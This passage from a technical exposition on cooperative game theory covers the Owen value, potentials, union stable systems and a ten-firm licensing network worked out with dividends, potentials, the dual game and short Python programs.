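Wiese gives an example in which both cases occur. Three players are interchangeable. A single player earns nothing, each pair earns α, and all three together earn 1. If players 1 and 2 form a union, the Owen value gives each of them (1 + α)/4. This exceeds the Shapley value of 1/3 exactly when α is greater than 1/3, which is also exactly when the dividend of the grand coalition, 1 − 3α, is negative.

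Unions are especially valuable to players who compete with one another. The 29 buyers of the painting share only 2 of the 60 if they act separately. If they form a union, neither side can earn anything without the other, so the seller gets 30 and the buyers share 30, or about 1.03 each instead of 0.069.

Vidal-Puga studies what happens when the members of one union can leave it to act alone, or return, and everyone receives the Owen value. If these members move one at a time, and only when moving raises their own payoff, they always reach a point where none of them wants to move. The proof does not carry over to a version in which members of all the unions can leave.

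### The potentials for both values

Eyal Winter showed in *The consistency and potential for values of games with coalition structure* (1992) that Hart and Mas-Colell's potential approach leads to both the Aumann–Drèze value and the Owen value, with a different potential for each.

For the Aumann–Drèze value, a single number is enough. Add up the ordinary potentials of the subgames on the unions:

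P_AD(N) = Σ P(B), summed over all unions B

When a player leaves, only the term for that player's union changes, and it falls by the player's Shapley value in the subgame on the union. In the example, P_AD is P(12) + P(3) = 30 + 0 = 30. It falls to 0 if player 1 or player 2 leaves and stays at 30 if player 3 leaves, so the payoffs are 30, 30 and 0.

A single number cannot work for the Owen value. The Owen value is efficient, and the only efficient rule with an unweighted potential is the Shapley value. One can instead use a separate potential for each union B:

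P_B(N) = Σ Δ(T) / (m_T × |T ∩ B|), summed over all T that touch B

A player's payoff is the drop in their union's potential when they leave. When player i leaves union B, B's potential loses the terms for coalitions that contain i, and these terms add up to i's Owen value. The other terms stay the same because their coalitions keep all their members and still intersect the same unions.

This P_B is the ordinary potential of the internal game, so the usual recursion computes it without dividends. For the union {1,2}, the internal worths are 15 for player 1 alone, 0 for player 2 alone and 90 for both together. The corresponding potentials are 15, 0 and (90 + 15 + 0)/2 = 52.5. Player 1 gets 52.5 − 0 = 52.5, and player 2 gets 52.5 − 15 = 37.5.

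With several potentials, contributions balance within a union and between whole unions, but they can differ between players of different unions. Players 1 and 2, who share a union, each lose 37.5 if the other leaves. Player 1 loses 22.5 if player 3 leaves, but player 3 loses 30 if player 1 leaves. The unions {1,2} and {3} each lose 30 if the other leaves. Calvo and Gutiérrez report that the Owen value is the only efficient rule with balanced contributions both between unions and within them.

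Unions can also be nested, as when local branches belong to parties and parties to blocs. One then divides each dividend equally among the blocs, then each bloc's share equally among its parties, and so on down to the players. Calvo, Lasaga and Winter use the potential to characterize this rule in *The principle of balanced contributions and hierarchies of cooperation*.

### Unions and a graph together

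Players in unions may also have limited communication. Vázquez-Brage, Garcia-Jurado and Carreras (1996) combine unions with a communication graph in *The Owen value applied to games with graph-restricted communication*. To compute the value, one first builds Myerson's restricted game and then applies Owen's rule to its dividends.

On the path 1–2–3, the restricted dividends are 60 for coalition 12 and 60 for coalition 123. With the unions {1,2} and {3}, players 1 and 2 get 30 each from the dividend of 12. The dividend of 123 gives 30 to each union, so players 1 and 2 get 15 each and player 3 gets 30. The payoffs are (45, 45, 30), compared with a Myerson value of (50, 50, 20). The union lowers its members' total payoff by 10, instead of by 5 with all links present, because the missing link moves the dividend of coalition 13 to coalition 123, where players 1 and 2 together count as one.

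Belonging to the same union does not let players communicate. If players 1 and 3 form the union instead, they still earn nothing without player 2, so the restricted dividends stay the same. Owen's rule then gives (45, 60, 15). A program that treated each union as a set of links would wrongly move the 30 back to coalition 13.

Two special cases are useful for testing a program. Casajus (2006) points out in *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure* that the combined value equals the Owen value on a complete graph, and the Myerson value if the unions are the components of the graph. In the second case, every coalition with a nonzero restricted dividend lies within one union, so its members share the dividend equally.

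Casajus proposes a different combination, in which the graph shows how players form bargaining blocs but does not limit what they can produce. In one example, any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 1, and player 4 adds nothing. Players 1 and 2 are each linked to player 4, and player 3 has no links.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, unions {1,2,4} and {3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
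| Myerson | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Casajus | 5/12 | 5/12 | 0 | 1/6 |

Casajus lets the components arrive in random order and applies the Myerson value within each component to what that component adds. If the component of players 1, 2 and 4 arrives first, player 4 is needed to connect players 1 and 2, so each of the three gets 1/3. If player 3 arrives first, either player 1 or player 2 is enough to earn 1, so players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each. Each player's payoff is the average of the two cases. These payoffs suit a situation in which player 4 holds a bloc together but the work itself does not depend on the links.

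### Union stable systems

Factors other than links between pairs of players can also restrict cooperation. For example, a committee may need a quorum of three, or a worker may be unable to start without a supervisor. Algaba, Bilbao and colleagues (1999) model such restrictions in *The Myerson Value for Union Stable Systems* with a family F of feasible coalitions. They require the union of any two overlapping feasible coalitions to be feasible too, because the shared players can act as intermediaries.

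The components of a coalition S are the maximal feasible coalitions inside S. Two components cannot overlap, since their union would then be a larger feasible coalition inside S. The restricted game v^F gives S the sum of its components' worths, as on a graph. However, the components need not include every player in S, because a player alone may not form a feasible coalition. A player in no component adds nothing to the worth of S, and a coalition that contains no feasible coalition has worth 0.

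Every coalition outside F has a dividend of zero in v^F, by the same induction as for disconnected coalitions on a graph. The recursion for dividends can therefore skip these coalitions.

Algaba and colleagues give an example with four players, the feasible coalitions {1}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4}, and worths v(S) = |S| − 1. The dividends are

- 0 for {1}
- 2 for {1,2,3}
- 2 for {2,3,4}
- 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 for the grand coalition

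Players 1 and 4 each get 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, and players 2 and 3 each get 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/4 = 13/12. No graph could produce this family, because on a graph each player alone is a connected coalition.

If the union of overlapping feasible coalitions is not feasible, the restricted game may not make sense. *The value in games with restricted cooperation* (Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, 2015) gives an example with three players who are feasible alone and in the pairs {1,2} and {2,3}, but not all together. Both pairs are components of the grand coalition. If each player earns 10 alone and each pair earns 25, adding the worths of the components gives 50, which counts player 2's own 10 twice.

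Calvo and Gutiérrez-López solve this by applying the recursion for dividends directly to any family of feasible coalitions. The dividends here are 10 for each player and 5 for each feasible pair, so the payoffs are 12.5, 15 and 12.5. They add up to 40, which the players can earn only if player 2 can work in both pairs at once. If player 2 has to choose one pair, the players can earn only 25 + 10 = 35, which is less than the total payoffs.

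### Generating the family from its basis

A union stable family can contain many coalitions, but its basis is enough to specify it. The basis consists of the feasible coalitions that are not the union of two other feasible coalitions that overlap, which Algaba and colleagues call supports. In the example, the supports are {1}, {1,2,3} and {2,3,4}, and the union of the last two is the grand coalition. On a graph, the supports are the single players and the linked pairs.

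The following function recovers the whole family by repeatedly adding the union of every two overlapping coalitions to the list until no new coalitions appear. It then computes the payoffs, again numbering coalitions by their binary digits.

```python
def payoffs(supports, v, n):
    F, new = set(supports), list(supports)
    while new:                      # join overlapping coalitions
        A = new.pop()
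        for B in list(F):
            if A & B and (A | B) not in F:
                F.add(A | B)
                new.append(A | B)
    d, pay = {}, [0] * n
    for C in sorted(F):             # a subset has a smaller number
        d[C] = v[C] - sum(d[T] for T in d if (T & C) == T)
        size = bin(C).count("1")
        for i in range(n):
            if C & (1 << i):
                pay[i] += d[C] / size
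    return pay
```

The number of steps grows with the square of the number of feasible coalitions, excluding the time needed to divide the dividends. A small basis can still generate a large family of feasible coalitions. For example, a star with 29 leaves has 59 supports but more than 500 million connected coalitions.

Supports also replace links in Myerson's fairness property. When a support is removed and the family is regenerated from the others, all members of that support gain or lose the same amount. Without {2,3,4} in the example, players 1, 2 and 3 get 2/3 each and player 4 gets nothing. Players 2, 3 and 4 each lose 5/12, while player 1 gains 1/4. Algaba and colleagues prove that no other rule is fair in this sense while also distributing exactly the worth of each component and giving nothing to players outside all components.

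*The position value for union stable systems* (Algaba, Bilbao and Borm, 2000) uses the basis to define a position value, treating supports with at least two members as conferences. In the example, {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} each earn 2 alone, and the two earn 3 together, so each has a Shapley value of 3/2. Dividing each conference's 3/2 equally among its three members gives payoffs of (1/2, 1, 1, 1/2).

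### Formulas for augmenting systems

Bilbao's formulas compute the Myerson value from the original worths, without building the restricted game. They also work for many families of feasible coalitions that do not come from a graph, provided the family is an augmenting system. An augmenting system is a union stable system that includes the empty set and has every player in some feasible coalition. Also, if a feasible coalition S lies inside a larger feasible coalition T, it must be possible to add some player from T outside S to S and get another feasible coalition. Every feasible coalition can then grow from a single player, one player at a time.

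Bilbao calls a player outside S an augmentation of S if S remains feasible when that player joins. On a graph, the augmentations of a connected coalition are its outside neighbours. The formulas for the payoffs and the potential are the same as before, except that augmentations replace outside neighbours and feasible coalitions replace connected ones.

Suppose a team can start at either end of a line of four players and grow by one neighbour at a time. Bilbao lists this family: {1}, {4}, {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and the grand coalition, besides the empty set. With v(S) = |S| − 1, the single players earn nothing and the other coalitions have these weights:

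| Coalition | Worth | Augmentation | Weight added for members | Weight subtracted for the augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 34 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 123 | 2 | 4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 234 | 2 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 1234 | 3 | none | 1/4 | |

Player 1 gets 1/6 + 2/12 + 3/4 − 2/4 = 7/12. Player 2 gets 1/6 + 2/12 + 2/12 + 3/4 − 1/3 = 11/12. By symmetry, player 3 gets 11/12 and player 4 gets 7/12, and the total is 3.

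A different rule averages marginal contributions only over the orders in which every coalition formed along the way is feasible. The only such orders here are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1, so the rule gives (1/2, 1, 1, 1/2). Calvo and Gutiérrez-López object that some families allow no such order, and that the payoffs can be counterintuitive when such orders exist. A program that discards infeasible orders computes this rule instead of the Shapley value of the restricted game.

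Bilbao's formulas take time polynomial in the number of feasible coalitions, so they don't help when that number is huge. The family of teams that grow from either end has only 2n members, including the empty set, so 30 players have 59 non-empty feasible coalitions.

Bilbao's formulas can also fail on a union stable system that is not augmenting. Suppose player 1 can earn 6 alone or hire players 2 and 3 as an inseparable pair, in which case the three earn 30 together. The dividends are 6 for {1} and 24 for {1, 2, 3}, so the correct payoffs are 14, 8 and 8. No single player can join player 1, so {1} has no augmentations, and the formulas would give 16, 10 and 10, which add up to 36 instead of 30.

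### Choosing a model

One way to choose a model is to ask what a coalition with members in different unions could earn. If it could earn no more than its parts earn separately, the unions limit production and the Aumann–Drèze value fits, as might be the case for firms on separate islands. If members of different unions can work together as well as anyone else, and the unions serve only as bargaining blocs, the Owen value fits. Political parties bargaining over ministries are an example, provided that their members vote together.

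The worths of coalitions may already include the effects of the unions. In the licensing game of Aleandri and colleagues, the unions help determine what each coalition of firms earns, so the ordinary Shapley value is the right one. Applying Owen's rule would add a second effect, bargaining in blocs, which needs its own justification.

The basis of a list of feasible coalitions shows whether a graph can represent the list. If every one-player coalition is feasible and no support has more than two members, the two-member supports are the links of a graph, and all the methods for graphs apply. A larger support means that some group can cooperate only as a whole. If two feasible coalitions overlap but their union is infeasible, one should check whether the shared players can take part in both at once before using any rule that adds up the dividends.

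## A licensing network computed both ways

The players in the licensing game of Aleandri and colleagues are ten technology firms in three sectors, linked by a network of sharing agreements. The payoffs are ordinary Shapley values, since the coalitions' worths already reflect the sectors and the links. Ten firms are few enough to follow both methods by hand from the list of links to the payoffs.

### The network and the worths

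Firms 1, 2 and 3 form sector A, firms 4, 5 and 6 form sector B, and firms 7, 8, 9 and 10 form sector C. The links are

- between sectors: 1–4, 1–5, 1–6, 1–7, 2–4, 3–4, 3–10, 4–7, 5–8, 6–9, 6–10
- within sectors: 1–2, 4–5, 5–6

Aleandri and colleagues present the network as a drawing, and this list is a reconstruction from their tables. It reproduces all their nonzero dividends and every ratio of β to α at which two firms swap places in the ranking, but a different list might also do so.

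Firms compete only within their sector, so a firm loses nothing by licensing its technology to a neighbour in another sector. Each such licence is worth α. The neighbour can then sublicense the technology to its own neighbours, except those in the original firm's sector, and each sublicence is worth β.

Firm 1, for example, has licences with firms 4, 5, 6 and 7. Firm 4 can sublicense to 5 and 7, firm 5 to 4, 6 and 8, firm 6 to 5, 9 and 10, and firm 7 to 4. The four licences and nine sublicences give v(1) = 4α + 9β. The sublicences reach only seven different firms, because firms 4 and 5 each receive two, so a program that counted firms instead of sublicences would compute a different game.

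For a general definition, take a sector S and a coalition T inside it. For each firm h outside S, let w be the number of links from h to firms outside S. Then

v(T) = α × (number of links from T to other sectors) + β × Σ w

The sum runs over the firms h outside S that have a link to at least one member of T. If a coalition has members in several sectors, its worth is the sum of the worths of its parts in each sector:

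v(T) = v(T ∩ A) + v(T ∩ B) + v(T ∩ C)

The coalition's members do not have to be linked to one another. Firms 1 and 3 have no link, but together they still count as one coalition, not two components.

All the information about sublicences fits in one table:

| Sector | Outside firm h | Neighbours of h in the sector | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 6 | 1 | 3 |
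| A | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 9, 10 | 2 |

A firm can have different weights for different sectors, so storing a single weight for each firm is a mistake. For example, firm 4 has five links, three to sector A and one to sector C, so its weight is 2 for sector A and 4 for sector C.

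The weights add up to 30. Each of the 11 links between sectors counts as a licence at both ends, so the grand coalition is worth 22α + 30β. The payoffs must add up to this amount.

### The dividends

When two firms in the same sector share a neighbour, together they can use its sublicences only once. Firms 1 and 2 are worth 4α + 9β and α + 2β alone, but only 5α + 9β together, because both reach firm 4. The pair's dividend is therefore −2β.

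The quickest way to find all the dividends is to treat each row of the table as a separate game. In the first row, any one of firms 1, 2 and 3 is enough to earn the 2β from firm 4's sublicences. This is the game of the three mechanics again, so the dividends are 2β for each firm, −2β for each pair and 2β for all three together. A row with only one neighbour in the sector adds βw to that neighbour's dividend and affects no other coalition. The licences also affect only the dividends of single firms.

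For sector A, this gives

| Coalition | Licences | Firms 5, 6, 7 and 10 | Firm 4 | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4α | 7β | 2β | 4α + 9β |
| 2 | α | 0 | 2β | α + 2β |
| 3 | 2α | β | 2β | 2α + 3β |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2β | −2β |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | −2β | −2β |
| 23 | 0 | 0 | −2β | −2β |
| 123 | 0 | 0 | 2β | 2β |

The dividends add up to 7α + 10β, which is the worth of the whole sector. Firm 1 gets its own dividend, half of the dividends of 12 and 13, and a third of the dividend of 123:

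4α + 9β − β − β + 2β/3 = 4α + 23β/3

Sector B has the same pattern, because firms 4, 5 and 6 all share firm 1, again with a weight of 2. In sector C only firms 9 and 10 share a neighbour, firm 6, so they are the only pair with a nonzero dividend, which is −2β. Each sector's single firms also have nonzero dividends, so 7 + 7 + 5 = 19 of the 1,023 coalitions have nonzero dividends.

A shared neighbour does not always create dividends for larger coalitions. Aleandri and colleagues state that the game fails to be additive whenever β is positive and two firms in a sector share an outside neighbour, but their proof also requires w to be positive for that neighbour. A neighbour with no links outside the sector has nobody to sublicense to, so the two firms lose nothing by sharing it.

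### Why no dividend crosses sectors

The count of 19 assumes that every coalition with members in different sectors has a dividend of zero. This follows because dividends are additive. Δ(T) is a signed sum of worths, so if a game is the sum of several games, each of its dividends is the sum of the corresponding dividends in those games.

The licensing game is the sum of three games, one for each sector. In the game for sector A, a coalition T is worth v(T ∩ A). Firms outside sector A add nothing, so they are null players, and every coalition that contains one of them has a zero dividend. The same holds for the other two sectors. If T has members in two or more sectors, it contains an outsider to each of the three sectors, so its dividend is zero in all three games and therefore in their sum.

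This leaves 29 coalitions to check for nonzero dividends: 7 inside sector A, 7 inside sector B and 15 inside sector C.

Aleandri and colleagues prove the same result by induction on the size of T, but the printed proof contains two mistakes that cancel out. When they subtract the dividends of the smaller coalitions inside T, they leave out the parts T ∩ A, T ∩ B and T ∩ C themselves. This leaves

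Δ(T) = Δ(T ∩ A) + Δ(T ∩ B) + Δ(T ∩ C)

The proof then sets the terms on the right to zero by the induction hypothesis. But that hypothesis covers only coalitions that cross sectors, and each of these parts lies inside a single sector. For firms 1 and 4, the right-hand side is (4α + 9β) + (4α + 5β), which is not zero.

The induction works if one includes what is missing. By the induction hypothesis, the only smaller coalitions with nonzero dividends lie inside one of the parts. The dividends inside T ∩ A, including its own, add up to v(T ∩ A), and likewise for the other parts. Subtracting all of them from v(T) leaves zero.

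### The potential

Aleandri and colleagues compute the payoffs from the potential instead. Their formula is a good case for the guess-and-check procedure.

Consider an outside firm with weight w and k neighbours in a coalition T. The potential of its small game is the sum of the dividends divided by coalition size. With one neighbour this is βw. With two it is 2βw − βw/2 = βw(1 + 1/2), and with three it is 3βw − 3βw/2 + βw/3 = βw(1 + 1/2 + 1/3). The natural guess for k neighbours is

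βw(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)

with 0 if k = 0. For a coalition T inside one sector, P(T) is then α times the number of links from T to other sectors, plus one such term for each outside firm. For a coalition with members in several sectors, P(T) is the sum over its parts.

To prove the guess, we need to check that Σ [P(T) − P(T∖i)], summed over the members i of T, equals v(T) for *every* coalition T. Suppose first that T lies inside one sector. When firm i leaves T, three things can happen to the terms:

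- The licence term falls by α for each of i's links to other sectors.
- The term for an outside neighbour of i loses its last fraction, so it falls by βw/k, where k counts the neighbour's links to T before i leaves.
- The terms for all other outside firms stay the same.

Over all members of T, these decreases add up to v(T). Each link from T to other sectors contributes α. An outside firm with k neighbours in T contributes βw/k for each of them, or βw in total, and an outside firm with no neighbours in T contributes nothing.

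If T has members in several sectors, removing a firm changes only the term for that firm's sector. The decreases within each sector add up to the worth of T's members in that sector, and these worths add up to v(T). The guess is also 0 for the empty coalition, so it is the potential.

Removing firm i from the grand coalition now gives the payoff:

φᵢ(v) = α × (number of i's links to other sectors) + β Σ w/k

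The sum runs over i's neighbours h in other sectors, and k is the number of links from h to i's sector. This is the power index that Aleandri and colleagues define at the start of their paper, before they introduce the game.

In sector A the potential is

7α + 2β(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 3β + 3β + β + β = 7α + 35β/3

Without firm 1, the coalition of firms 2 and 3 has potential 3α + 2β(1 + 1/2) + β = 3α + 4β. The difference is 4α + 23β/3, as before. The other sectors' potentials do not change when firm 1 leaves, so we do not need to compute them.

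### Removing a player does not remove the firm

A subgame has fewer players but the same network. If firm 7 stops being a player, firm 1 can still license to it, and firm 7 can still sublicense to firm 4. The worth of firm 1 alone is still 4α + 9β. All degrees and weights w must therefore stay as they are in the full network.

Firm 7's correct payoff is 2α + 8β. Deleting firm 7 from the network and recomputing the potential gives a different payoff, because the deletion removes the links 1–7 and 4–7 at both ends and lowers the weights of firms 1 and 4. The potential is 22α + 103β/3 for the full game and 18α + 62β/3 for the smaller network, so subtracting would give firm 7 a payoff of 4α + 41β/3.

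Adding up the payoffs reveals this mistake. If one makes it for every firm, one counts the loss of each licence twice, once for each of its two firms, and the total includes 44α instead of 22α.

The licensing game differs from Myerson's restricted game because firms outside a coalition still receive its technology. In Myerson's game, a player who leaves can no longer connect the others, so it is correct to delete that player from the graph.

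### The dual game

The share w/k has a simpler explanation than either calculation suggests. The dual game v* assigns to each coalition S the amount that the grand coalition loses when S leaves:

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S)

The dual game has the same Shapley value as v. When player i joins a coalition S in the dual game, i adds v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S∪{i})). This is i's marginal contribution in the original game when the players arrive in the reverse order. Every order is as likely as its reverse, so i's average marginal contribution is the same in both games.

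In the original game, any one of firms 1, 2 and 3 is enough to earn the 2β from firm 4's sublicences, so the grand coalition loses it only if all three leave. The dual of this small game is therefore 2β times the unanimity game of the coalition 123. It has one dividend instead of seven, and each of the three firms gets a third of it.

The same argument works for every row of the table. An outside firm with k neighbours in the sector has one dividend of βw in the dual game, which those k neighbours share equally. The dual of the whole licensing game has 13 nonzero dividends:

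- one for each single firm, from its licences and from the neighbours that it does not share within its sector
- 2β for 123, from firm 4
- 2β for 456, from firm 1
- 2β for firms 9 and 10, from firm 6

Firm 1's own dividend in the dual game is 4α + 7β, so its payoff is 4α + 7β + 2β/3 = 4α + 23β/3.

Piccolo and Tagarelli (2026), in *The CriticalSet problem*, study networks that link contributors to items, such as editors to Wikipedia articles. A coalition of contributors is worth the number of items whose contributors all belong to it, so the game has the same form as the dual licensing game with every weight equal to 1. Each item is a unanimity game that gives each of its k contributors 1/k. Piccolo and Tagarelli can therefore compute all the payoffs in one pass over the links, even for a Wikipedia network with more than 250 million links. But they prove that finding the group of a given size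 whose departure would isolate the most items is NP-hard.

The original licensing game corresponds to the "coverage game" in *MaxShapley* (2025), a paper on crediting the sources behind AI-generated search answers. Each player covers some points, and the players who cover a point share its value equally. This follows from symmetry, because in the small game for one point, the players who cover it are interchangeable and the others add nothing.

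*Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier example. In one of its games, a coalition is worth the number of its members plus the number of other nodes linked to them. A node with d neighbours counts as soon as it or any neighbour joins, so these d + 1 players each get 1/(d + 1) for it. The paper gives an exact algorithm that takes time proportional to the number of nodes and links. On the power grid of the western United States, it was about 1,600 times faster than random sampling with a 10% error margin.

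The dual game does not give the correct payoffs for every rule, however. If a weighted Shapley value gives firm 9 weight 2 and firm 10 weight 1, the original dividends from firm 6's sublicences give firm 9 a payoff of 2β − 4β/3 = 2β/3 and firm 10 a payoff of 2β − 2β/3 = 4β/3. The dual game has a single dividend of 2β, and sharing it in proportion to the weights gives firm 9 4β/3 and firm 10 2β/3.

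### Computing the index

A short program computes the index without listing any coalitions:

```python
from fractions import Fraction

links = [(1,4), (1,5), (1,6), (1,7), (2,4), (3,4), (3,10), (4,7),
         (5,8), (6,9), (6,10), (1,2), (4,5), (5,6)]
sector = {i: "A" if i < 4 else "B" if i < 7 else "C"
          for i in range(1, 11)}
nbr = {i: set() for i in sector}
for i, j in links:
    nbr[i].add(j)
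    nbr[j].add(i)

for i in sector:
    a, b = 0, Fraction(0)           # the payoff is a*alpha + b*beta
    for h in nbr[i]:
        if sector[h] != sector[i]:
            k = sum(sector[j] == sector[i] for j in nbr[h])
            a += 1
            b += Fraction(len(nbr[h]) - k, k)
    print(i, a, b)
```

The last column of the following table uses α = 60 and β = 30:

| Firm | Payoff | With α = 60 and β = 30 |
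|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4α + 23β/3 | 470 |
| 2 | α + 2β/3 | 80 |
| 3 | 2α + 5β/3 | 170 |
| 4 | 4α + 11β/3 | 350 |
| 5 | 2α + 2β/3 | 140 |
| 6 | 3α + 5β/3 | 230 |
| 7 | 2α + 8β | 360 |
| 8 | α + 3β | 150 |
| 9 | α + β | 90 |
| 10 | 2α + 2β | 180 |
| Sum | 22α + 30β | 2,220 |

Firm 7 has half as many licences as firm 4 but gets slightly more here. Its two neighbours, firms 1 and 4, are well connected, and it shares neither of them with another firm in its sector. Firms 4 and 7 tie when 2α + 8β = 4α + 11β/3, which gives β/α = 6/13, and firm 7 gets more at higher ratios.

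Aleandri and colleagues rank the firms for ratios from 0 to 1, but most of the rankings in their table are in the wrong column. The table omits the ranking for ratios just above 0, puts each later ranking one column too early, and repeats the last one. At the example's ratio of 1/2, firm 3 gets 170 and firm 8 gets 150, but the table shows them tied for all ratios between 6/13 and 3/4. They tie only at 3/4. The text also describes firm 1 as first at every ratio, which is true within the table's range, but firm 7 overtakes it when β is more than six times α.

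The economics index IDEAS lists the 2025 preprint by Aleandri and colleagues but no journal version. Anyone who uses the paper's proofs or tables should check whether a later version has corrected them.

### What the payoffs mean

Aleandri and colleagues note that the core of the licensing game is often empty, and they adopt the Shapley value to give their index a foundation of stability. But the Shapley value cannot make the payoffs stable in the sense of the core if β is positive. The firms' individual worths add up to 22α + 40β, and there is only 22α + 30β to share, so some firm must get less than it could earn alone. Firm 1, for example, gets 4α + 23β/3 but could earn 4α + 9β alone.

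The dual game shows that this affects groups of firms as well. Its dividends are all nonnegative, so its Shapley value gives each coalition S at least v*(S), the amount the others would lose without S. Since the payoffs add up to v(N), the remaining firms together get at most v(N) − v*(S), which is their own worth. So no coalition gets more than it would earn by itself. The index makes more sense as a way to divide credit for spreading technology than as a division of money that firms would accept voluntarily.

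Aleandri and colleagues also characterize the index by seven axioms stated without reference to the game. One of them, Constant Increment, applies when every link between sectors involves the same firm. If this firm adds a link to another firm in its own sector, the total gain of its neighbours in other sectors must always be the same. The formula satisfies this because the new link raises the firm's weight w by 1. If the firm has k neighbours in a single other sector, each gains β/k, so the total gain is β.

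A new link between sectors can help some firms and harm others. Suppose firms 2 and 5 form a link:

| Firm | Change in payoff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3β/2 | It now shares firm 5 with firm 2 |
| 2 | α + 3β/2 | It gains a licence and half of firm 5's sublicences |
| 4 | −β/2 | It now shares firm 2 with firm 5 |
| 5 | α + β/2 | It gains a licence and half of firm 2's sublicence |
| 8 | β | Firm 5 can now sublicense to firm 2 |

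The two firms that form the link do not gain the same amount, so the index is not fair in Myerson's sense. The proof that the Myerson value is fair assumed that the potential of the game without player i does not depend on i's links. In the licensing game, this potential does depend on i's links, because firm 2 can still receive firm 5's technology and sublicense it to firm 1 even when it is no longer a player.

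## How the number of dividends grows as links are added

Aleandri and colleagues prefer the potential for their licensing network because dividends become "more problematic" as the number of links increases. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the difficulty to the number of firms with overlapping neighbourhoods, which is more accurate.

In the licensing game, adding a link never lowers the number of nonzero dividends, but many links leave it unchanged. In a game restricted by a graph, a single new link can remove all but one of the dividends. In the link game, each new link doubles the number of link sets that might have a nonzero dividend. A large number of dividends isn't always a problem, because they may follow a pattern that lets one add them up by hand.

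### Shared neighbours in the licensing game

Suppose an outside firm of weight w has k neighbours in a sector. Any one of them is enough to earn the βw from its sublicences. Every coalition of these neighbours therefore has a dividend of βw if it has an odd number of members and −βw if it has an even number. If w is positive, there are 2ᵏ − 1 nonzero dividends, while the potential needs only the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k:

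| Neighbours in the sector | Nonzero dividends | Potential, in units of βw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.833 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2.929 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 3.598 |

For any coalition, the dividends from different outside firms all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel. If β is positive, a coalition of two or more firms in a sector therefore has a nonzero dividend exactly when all its members share an outside neighbour of positive weight. A new link can only enlarge neighbourhoods and raise weights, so it never removes a dividend.

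Whether a new link creates more nonzero dividends depends on which firms it connects. In the network of ten firms, a link between firms 2 and 5 would change the sizes of some dividends but leave the number of nonzero ones at 19. Sectors A and B already have nonzero dividends for all seven of their coalitions, so only sector C can gain more. A link between firms 6 and 8 would create three, because firms 8, 9 and 10 would then all be linked to firm 6.

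The number of links is also a poor predictor of the number of nonzero dividends when comparing networks. For example, a network might have two sectors of ten firms, with each firm linked to all the others in its own sector and to exactly one firm in the other sector. This network has 45 + 45 + 10 = 100 links. Because no two firms in a sector share an outside neighbour, the game has only 20 nonzero dividends, one of α + 9β for each firm.

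If the same 20 firms have only ten links, all from one firm in the first sector to the ten firms in the second, there are 11 nonzero dividends, one for each firm that has a link. The central firm's weight for the second sector is zero because it has no firm outside that sector to sublicense to. If it adds a link to one other firm in its own sector, its weight becomes 1, and all 1,023 coalitions in the second sector get a nonzero dividend. The network then has 11 links and 1,024 nonzero dividends.

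No dividend crosses sectors, so the sizes of the sectors limit the number of nonzero dividends. Two sectors of ten firms can have at most 2 × 1,023 = 2,046, a number reached if all 190 possible links are present. Thirty firms can have at most 3,069 if they form three sectors of ten, and at most 70 if they form ten sectors of three. Computing dividends is therefore practical when sectors are small, however many links there are.

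Michalak and colleagues study centrality games without sectors, so the number of dividends has no comparable limit. In their game where a node counts as soon as it or a neighbour joins the coalition, a single node with 19 neighbours produces 1,048,575 dividends.

### Counting connected coalitions

In a graph-restricted game, only connected coalitions can have nonzero dividends. *Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games* (Skibski, Michalak and colleagues, 2014) shows how to compute the Myerson value by visiting each connected coalition once, in time on the order of the number of connected coalitions times the number of links. It is therefore worth estimating how many connected coalitions there are before starting.

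A new link never disconnects a coalition, and it connects at least the pair of players at its ends. So adding links to a given network always raises the count. Between networks, however, the number of links explains little:

| Network of 20 players | Links | Connected coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 19 | 210 |
| Star | 19 | 524,307 |
| Triangle with a line attached | 20 | 228 |
| Cycle | 20 | 381 |
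| Two triangles joined by a line | 21 | 247 |
| Star with two links between leaves | 21 | 524,310 |
| Ladder with ten rungs | 28 | 23,637 |
| Two complete groups of ten, matched one to one | 100 | 991,573 |
| Complete graph | 190 | 1,048,575 |

The path has n(n + 1)/2 connected coalitions, the cycle n² − n + 1, the star 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1 and the complete graph 2ⁿ − 1. Dossou-Olory (2018), in *Graphs and unicyclic graphs with extremal number of connected induced subgraphs*, proves that the path has the fewest connected coalitions of any connected graph and the complete graph the most. Dossou-Olory (2026), in *Bicyclic graphs with the smallest and largest numbers of connected sets*, finds the smallest and largest counts for connected graphs with n + 1 links, which are shown in the rows with 21 links. The smaller count is lower than the cycle's, although the cycle has one link fewer.

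The position of a new link matters as much as the choice of network. If the players on the path are numbered from 1 to 20, linking player 1 to player 3 adds 18 connected coalitions, linking it to player 20 adds 171, and linking it to player 14 adds 546. The link to player 14 creates a ring of 14 players with a line of six attached, and many stretches of the ring can be combined with any length of the line.

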